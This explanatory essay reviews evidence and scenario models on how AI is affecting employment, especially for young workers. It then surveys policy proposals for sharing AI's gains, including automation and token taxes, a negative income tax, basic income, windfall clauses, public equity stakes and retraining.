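The most serious doubt is whether the result holds outside ADP's customers, which tend to be larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the government's large American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. In a summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists attribute the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health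 care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The comparison ends in 2024, so it cannot show whether the gap's later widening also happened nationally.

The study's headline measure has also changed. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16 percent decline after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. The newer 19 percent figure does not include that adjustment. By the unadjusted measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened, but the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

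Several other studies find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the unemployment rate of recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for a first job. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. This does not rule out the payroll result, because a graduate who wanted a software job but waits tables counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also found no significant increase when they included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job.

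A Yale Budget Lab analysis from October 14, 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute much of young people's difficulty getting hired to remote work, which may make firms less willing to take on beginners. In their data, from online career profiles and job postings, the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. Fairlie and Wu, however, found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. The payroll data show fairly clearly that young people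 are struggling to get into AI-exposed jobs at ADP's client firms, but how much of this is due to AI remains uncertain.

### Projected job loss

Korinek and colleagues modeled what AI could do to US jobs by 2030. In their model, AI directly affects cognitive occupations, which employ about 62 percent of workers, but not other occupations, such as electrical work and construction.

The model starts by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of instances in which people actually use it for those tasks. In the middle scenario these shares are 30 and 40 percent, so AI does 12 percent of all work (0.30 × 0.40), either alone or with a person. The team's estimates for mid-2026 are 14 and 10 percent, which gives 1.4 percent.

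| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption on those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work AI does, alone or with a person | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
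| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The scenarios also differ in how much new work appears. In the modest case, AI automates 2 percent of tasks and people gain one new task for every two they lose, a net loss of 1 percent. In the substantial case, AI automates 9 percent and people gain one new task for every four they lose, a net loss of about 7 percent. In the extreme case, AI automates 27 percent and no new tasks appear, so the net loss is the full 27 percent. The net loss therefore grows faster across the scenarios than the share of tasks AI automates.

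Displaced workers then have to look for jobs, many in non-cognitive occupations, where pay is rising. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and other wages 34 percent higher. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP.

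The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. When demand for cognitive work falls, employers can cut pay or jobs. The team assumes that half of the gap between actual wages and the market-clearing level closes each year, and says there is no agreed estimate of this speed. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, cognitive pay would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If the gap took about seven years to halve, pay would end up slightly above the no-AI path and unemployment would reach 24 percent.

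Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the substantial case's middle position does not make it their best guess. They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI, and the typical answers lead to an outcome similar to the substantial case, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft saw the extreme case as a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest case understates what is already visible in the data.

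The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could close off the physical jobs that displaced office workers move into. It also leaves out slumps in demand, in which people who lose their jobs spend less, causing others to lose theirs. Either could make unemployment worse. The model assumes that a worker who switches to the other group immediately earns the going wage there, although displaced workers have typically taken pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent.

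### Entry-level office jobs

The best-known forecast of job loss comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If one cognitive job in five is entry-level, losing half of those entry-level jobs would cut cognitive employment by 10 percent. That is more than twice the decline in the substantial scenario and about half the decline in the extreme one.

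If employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI kept falling by 3 percent a year, it would take more than 20 years to halve. For Amodei's forecast to come true, the decline would have to become much faster, which could happen if AI systems that work on their own spread quickly through offices.

Economists at the AI companies describe less disruption so far. Ronnie Chatterji wrote in April 2026, in his introduction to Richmond's report, that AI's overall effect on the labor market "remains uneven and sometimes contradictory". McCrory and his co-authors on the scenarios call the effects so far "relatively muted", even though AI use has grown rapidly. Imas and his colleagues at Google DeepMind also see little change so far, and they expect AI to affect wages before employment. The payroll study has found the reverse for young workers, with employment changing before base pay, which excludes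 bonuses and stock.

These statements are about the present and Amodei's is about the future, so they can all be right. Chatterji warns against both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so low unemployment in 2026 would be expected in any of them, including the extreme one.

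## What these economists propose for sharing the gains

In the extreme 2030 scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI makes GDP 32 percent larger, but workers' total income barely changes because their share falls from 60 to 45 percent. If the economy without AI produced $100, workers would get $60 and owners of capital $40. With AI, it would produce $132, of which workers would still get about $60 and owners about $72.

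Cognitive workers start with about $37 of the $60 that goes to workers and lose 31 percent of it, while other workers' income rises by nearly the same dollar amount. Making up the loss would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so the gains could cover the transfer. But no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

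The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) emphasizes in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that labor income need not fall when labor's share of GDP does. Workers as a whole break even if the share drops to 45 percent and GDP rises by a third, or if it drops to 30 percent and GDP doubles. Tabarrok extended the Anthropic scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a whole would need a transfer only in the modest scenario, where AI adds little to output.

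Tabarrok also thinks compensating cognitive workers would be easier than the 9 percent figure suggests. Some of the adjustment happens as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead, though Tabarrok concedes this won't help much by 2030. Governments could also tax consumption more and wages less. At a labor share of 45 percent, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption would leave workers 55 cents better off in the long run, because owners of capital would do 55 percent of the consuming. Workers would probably gain less at first, because owners tend to save more of their income than workers do.

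Tabarrok cites as precedents US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's payment to slaveowners after abolition, which cost about 5 percent. Both were temporary and well below 9 percent.

Korinek and colleagues also describe a less favorable case, in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in their middle scenario but mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks for them, and leaves them searching longer for other work. Capital is also slow to expand, so its owners earn more from what they already have. GDP ends up only 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of that gain, or about $6 out of $7.20 in the $100 economy. Compensation is hardest to afford when AI is good enough to replace people but not to make the economy much richer.

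### Steering the technology

Governments would need to redistribute less if companies developed AI that raised the demand for workers. Economists call this directed technical change. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue for it in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), and their argument depends on how costly redistribution is.

Suppose a company can build one of two AI systems. System A adds $10 million to output but cuts wages by $4 million, so owners gain $14 million. System B adds only $8 million, of which workers get $2 million and owners get $6 million. If the government can move money at no cost, A is better because owners can give workers $6 million, which leaves workers $2 million ahead, as under B, and owners $8 million ahead. But if workers receive only 50 cents of each dollar that owners pay, B is better, because under A owners would have to give up $12 million to leave workers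 $2 million ahead, and would keep just $2 million themselves.

Steering is therefore more valuable where the safety net works badly. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the value of steering rises at first as technology makes labor less valuable, but declines beyond a certain point. Once wages are only a small part of most people's income, society has to rely more on redistribution.

McCrory plans to test whether Anthropic can steer its own technology, as part of a wider effort to weigh the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests. The test will be hard to design because one model can have both effects at once, as with Furman and his research assistant. Helping workers also might not make them more equal. McCrory expects AI to widen inequality because better-paid people are adopting it most, according to The Harvard Crimson.

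Competition is another obstacle. Anthropic (2026) argues in its Economic Policy Framework that a firm slowing down alone loses its market to rivals. It would support regulations and incentives that manage the pace of displacement at every firm, but only once disruption reaches the level it associates with about 10 percent unemployment. By then, many firms would already have reorganized around AI.

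### Taxes

Taxes can steer technology as well as raise money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which firms automate more than is good even for their own profits. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the savings, but those workers then spend less, and other firms bear much of the loss. When every firm does this, profits and wages both fall. In the model, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem, because it reduces what a firm gains by replacing a worker. Retraining and giving workers company shares help somewhat. A basic income would support people who lost their jobs but wouldn't change firms' incentive to automate. The comparison leaves out the cost of running such a tax and the politics of passing it.

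Governments also need a source of revenue that does not shrink with the labor share. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing most consumption at a uniform rate and taxing economic rents, which are returns above the minimum needed to attract an investment. If investors need a 7 percent return to build a data center and earn 20 percent, a tax on the extra 13 points would not stop them from building it, but a tax on the first 7 might.

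Consumption taxes work as long as people do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, his colleague at Virginia, also consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems use much of the economy's output, for example to build more computers. A tax on what people buy would miss that output. Governments might then have to tax computing hardware directly, even though this would discourage investment.

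*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a more targeted idea, a surcharge on the use of AI models that the seller would collect at the point of sale. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. A country could in principle tax its residents' AI use this way even if the models ran on servers abroad.

The main objection is that a token tax would slow useful adoption. In the first section's example, a lawyer reviews a contract for $50 when an AI system could do it for $40. A $12 tax would raise the AI's price to $52, so the lawyer would keep the work. The review would cost $10 more than it needs to, and the government would collect no tax on it. The tax also doesn't distinguish between automation and augmentation, so a nurse who drafts discharge instructions with AI would pay the same rate as a company that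 replaces its call center.

Taxing only final consumers would avoid much of this, because firms would still choose the cheaper way to do the work. A value-added tax (VAT) works this way, and all 38 OECD countries except the United States have one. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a token tax on end users while people remain the main consumers. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) lists token taxes and a VAT among nine groups of ideas for further study. The company says such taxes deserve serious attention even though they would cut its revenue.

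### Income support

At Google DeepMind, Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. A DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 policies, under conditions from mild disruption to an economy with almost no paid work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Its assessment was automated using multiple AI agents, so the results are closer to structured judgments than to evidence of how the policies perform.

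A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a set level:

payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings.

Under a negative income tax with a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone with no earnings receives $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, for a total of $17,000, and payments stop at earnings of $24,000. The policy suits an uncertain future because spending rises automatically as people lose work, and nobody has to prove that AI took their job. If almost everyone lost their earnings, it would become a basic income. It protects people from poverty but not from a large fall in income. A lawyer who used to earn $150,000 and now earns nothing would also get $12,000, so a negative income tax alone would not provide the compensation in Anthropic's calculation.

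Universal basic income pays everyone, whatever they earn. At $12,000 a year for each US adult, it would cost about $3 trillion before any of the money came back in taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) acknowledges that a basic income is expensive and could reduce work, but says some form of it may become necessary if AI automates nearly all labor. It also recommends tying the payment to a measure such as total output. In an economy growing by 15 percent a year, a fixed payment would shrink to a quarter of its original share of output within ten years.

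Elizabeth Rhodes of the nonprofit OpenResearch led the best-known recent American study of unconditional cash payments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund it. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In results published in 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their employment rate was 2 percentage points lower. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent about $310 a month more, with the largest increases going to food, rent and transportation.

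The study gives good evidence of how people respond to extra money when jobs are available, but much less evidence of how they would respond in an economy with little work. Recipients knew the payments would end, so they had a reason to stay employed. There were too few recipients to affect local wages or prices, and nobody's taxes rose to pay for the program. The drop in hours counts as a drawback today, but if employers needed fewer people, it might leave more of the remaining work for others.

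Anthropic's framework relies more on existing programs, at least at first, and ties the response to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it suggests measures such as wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. US evidence on wage insurance is encouraging, but studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. At about 10 percent, unemployment benefits would last longer automatically, without a new act of Congress, and people who had used them up could receive monthly payments for basic needs.

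However, unemployment could be a poor guide. In the version of the extreme scenario where wages adjust immediately, cognitive workers' pay collapses but overall unemployment is only 3.1 percent, so a response triggered by unemployment alone would never begin. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, labor force participation and the labor share, but it sets no thresholds for them.

### Shares in AI's profits

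Governments can also share the gains by giving people part of the capital that produces those gains. Trammell and Ho compare plans for universal redistribution after AGI, setting aside how the state raises the money and how much. With the same revenue, the state could send everyone a monthly payment or buy them assets that pay dividends. A later government could cancel the payments more easily than it could take back the assets, but people could lose money on the assets or sell them too early.

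Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary version for companies, the Windfall Clause, in a 2020 report. An AI company would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. It would do so before it was clear which company would earn them, because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely. In the report's illustration, the company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything higher. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe $209 billion.

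The clause's main weakness is enforcement. The company could move profits to affiliates the clause did not cover, or its shareholders could challenge the payments in court. A contract can anticipate some of this, but someone must have the right and the means to sue. The clause also only matters if a company earns several percent of world output, and a company that large would have unusual political power. A tax is easier to enforce, but one country's tax would do little for people elsewhere, while a company could agree to share its windfall worldwide.

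The Windfall Trust works on how to provide economic security when it no longer depends on having a job. Deric Cheng directs its research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)* (2026).

Proposals for public ownership have since reached the White House. After more than a year of talks with officials, OpenAI has reportedly offered 1 to 5 percent of its equity to start a public wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Altman has suggested that every leading AI company give 5 percent, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants half. No legal mechanism existed for any of these proposals in June 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as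 Sanders wants 50%*.

At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's article, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. That would not replace anyone's wages, although the stake could become significant if AI companies came to own much of the economy. Altman proposed a far larger plan earlier, in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. It would have large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value every year, alongside a tax on private land. He later discussed taxation with the economist Bill Gale in a GovAI webinar, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*.

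Anthropic wants to eventually extend the federal investment accounts that children now receive at birth to all working-age adults, with AI company shares as one possible source of funding. It concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon.

### Preparing workers

Some workers could cope with losing a job much better than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning of GovAI and Tomás Aguirre combined exposure to AI with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million have an above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million workers have high exposure and a low capacity to adapt. Most of them work in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86 percent are women.

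These results suggest where to send help first, but they may understate the harm from a large shock. A lawyer's skills transfer well to consulting or management today. If AI reduced hiring in all three fields at once, those skills would be worth much less.

Manning and Suchet Mittal have outlined an adjustment assistance program for workers displaced by automation, modeled on the one for Americans who lost jobs to foreign trade. It would start at about $700 million a year and grow as more workers lost jobs, possibly funded by a tax on large firms' AI revenue. For comparison, 9 percent of current US GDP is almost $3 trillion, about 4,000 times as much.

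Other proposals would pay employers to train people. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative policy group, suggest subsidies of $10,000 a year to firms that create formal trainee positions. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center wants to let firms deduct training costs as freely as they deduct the cost of AI systems. According to Anthropic's review, the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, but short programs tied to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly.

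OpenAI (2026) lists workforce and economic transition among its public policy priorities, alongside education and AI literacy. IAPS focuses on security and the governance of advanced AI and has been less prominent in the debate over income and jobs.

Training helps only if there are jobs to train for, and Anthropic accepts that retraining, job matching and help with moving may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor. Some of its early measures could then do harm. For instance, tax credits for firms that keep their workers would tie people's income more closely to employment as jobs disappeared. The company expects to phase out some of these measures if that happens.
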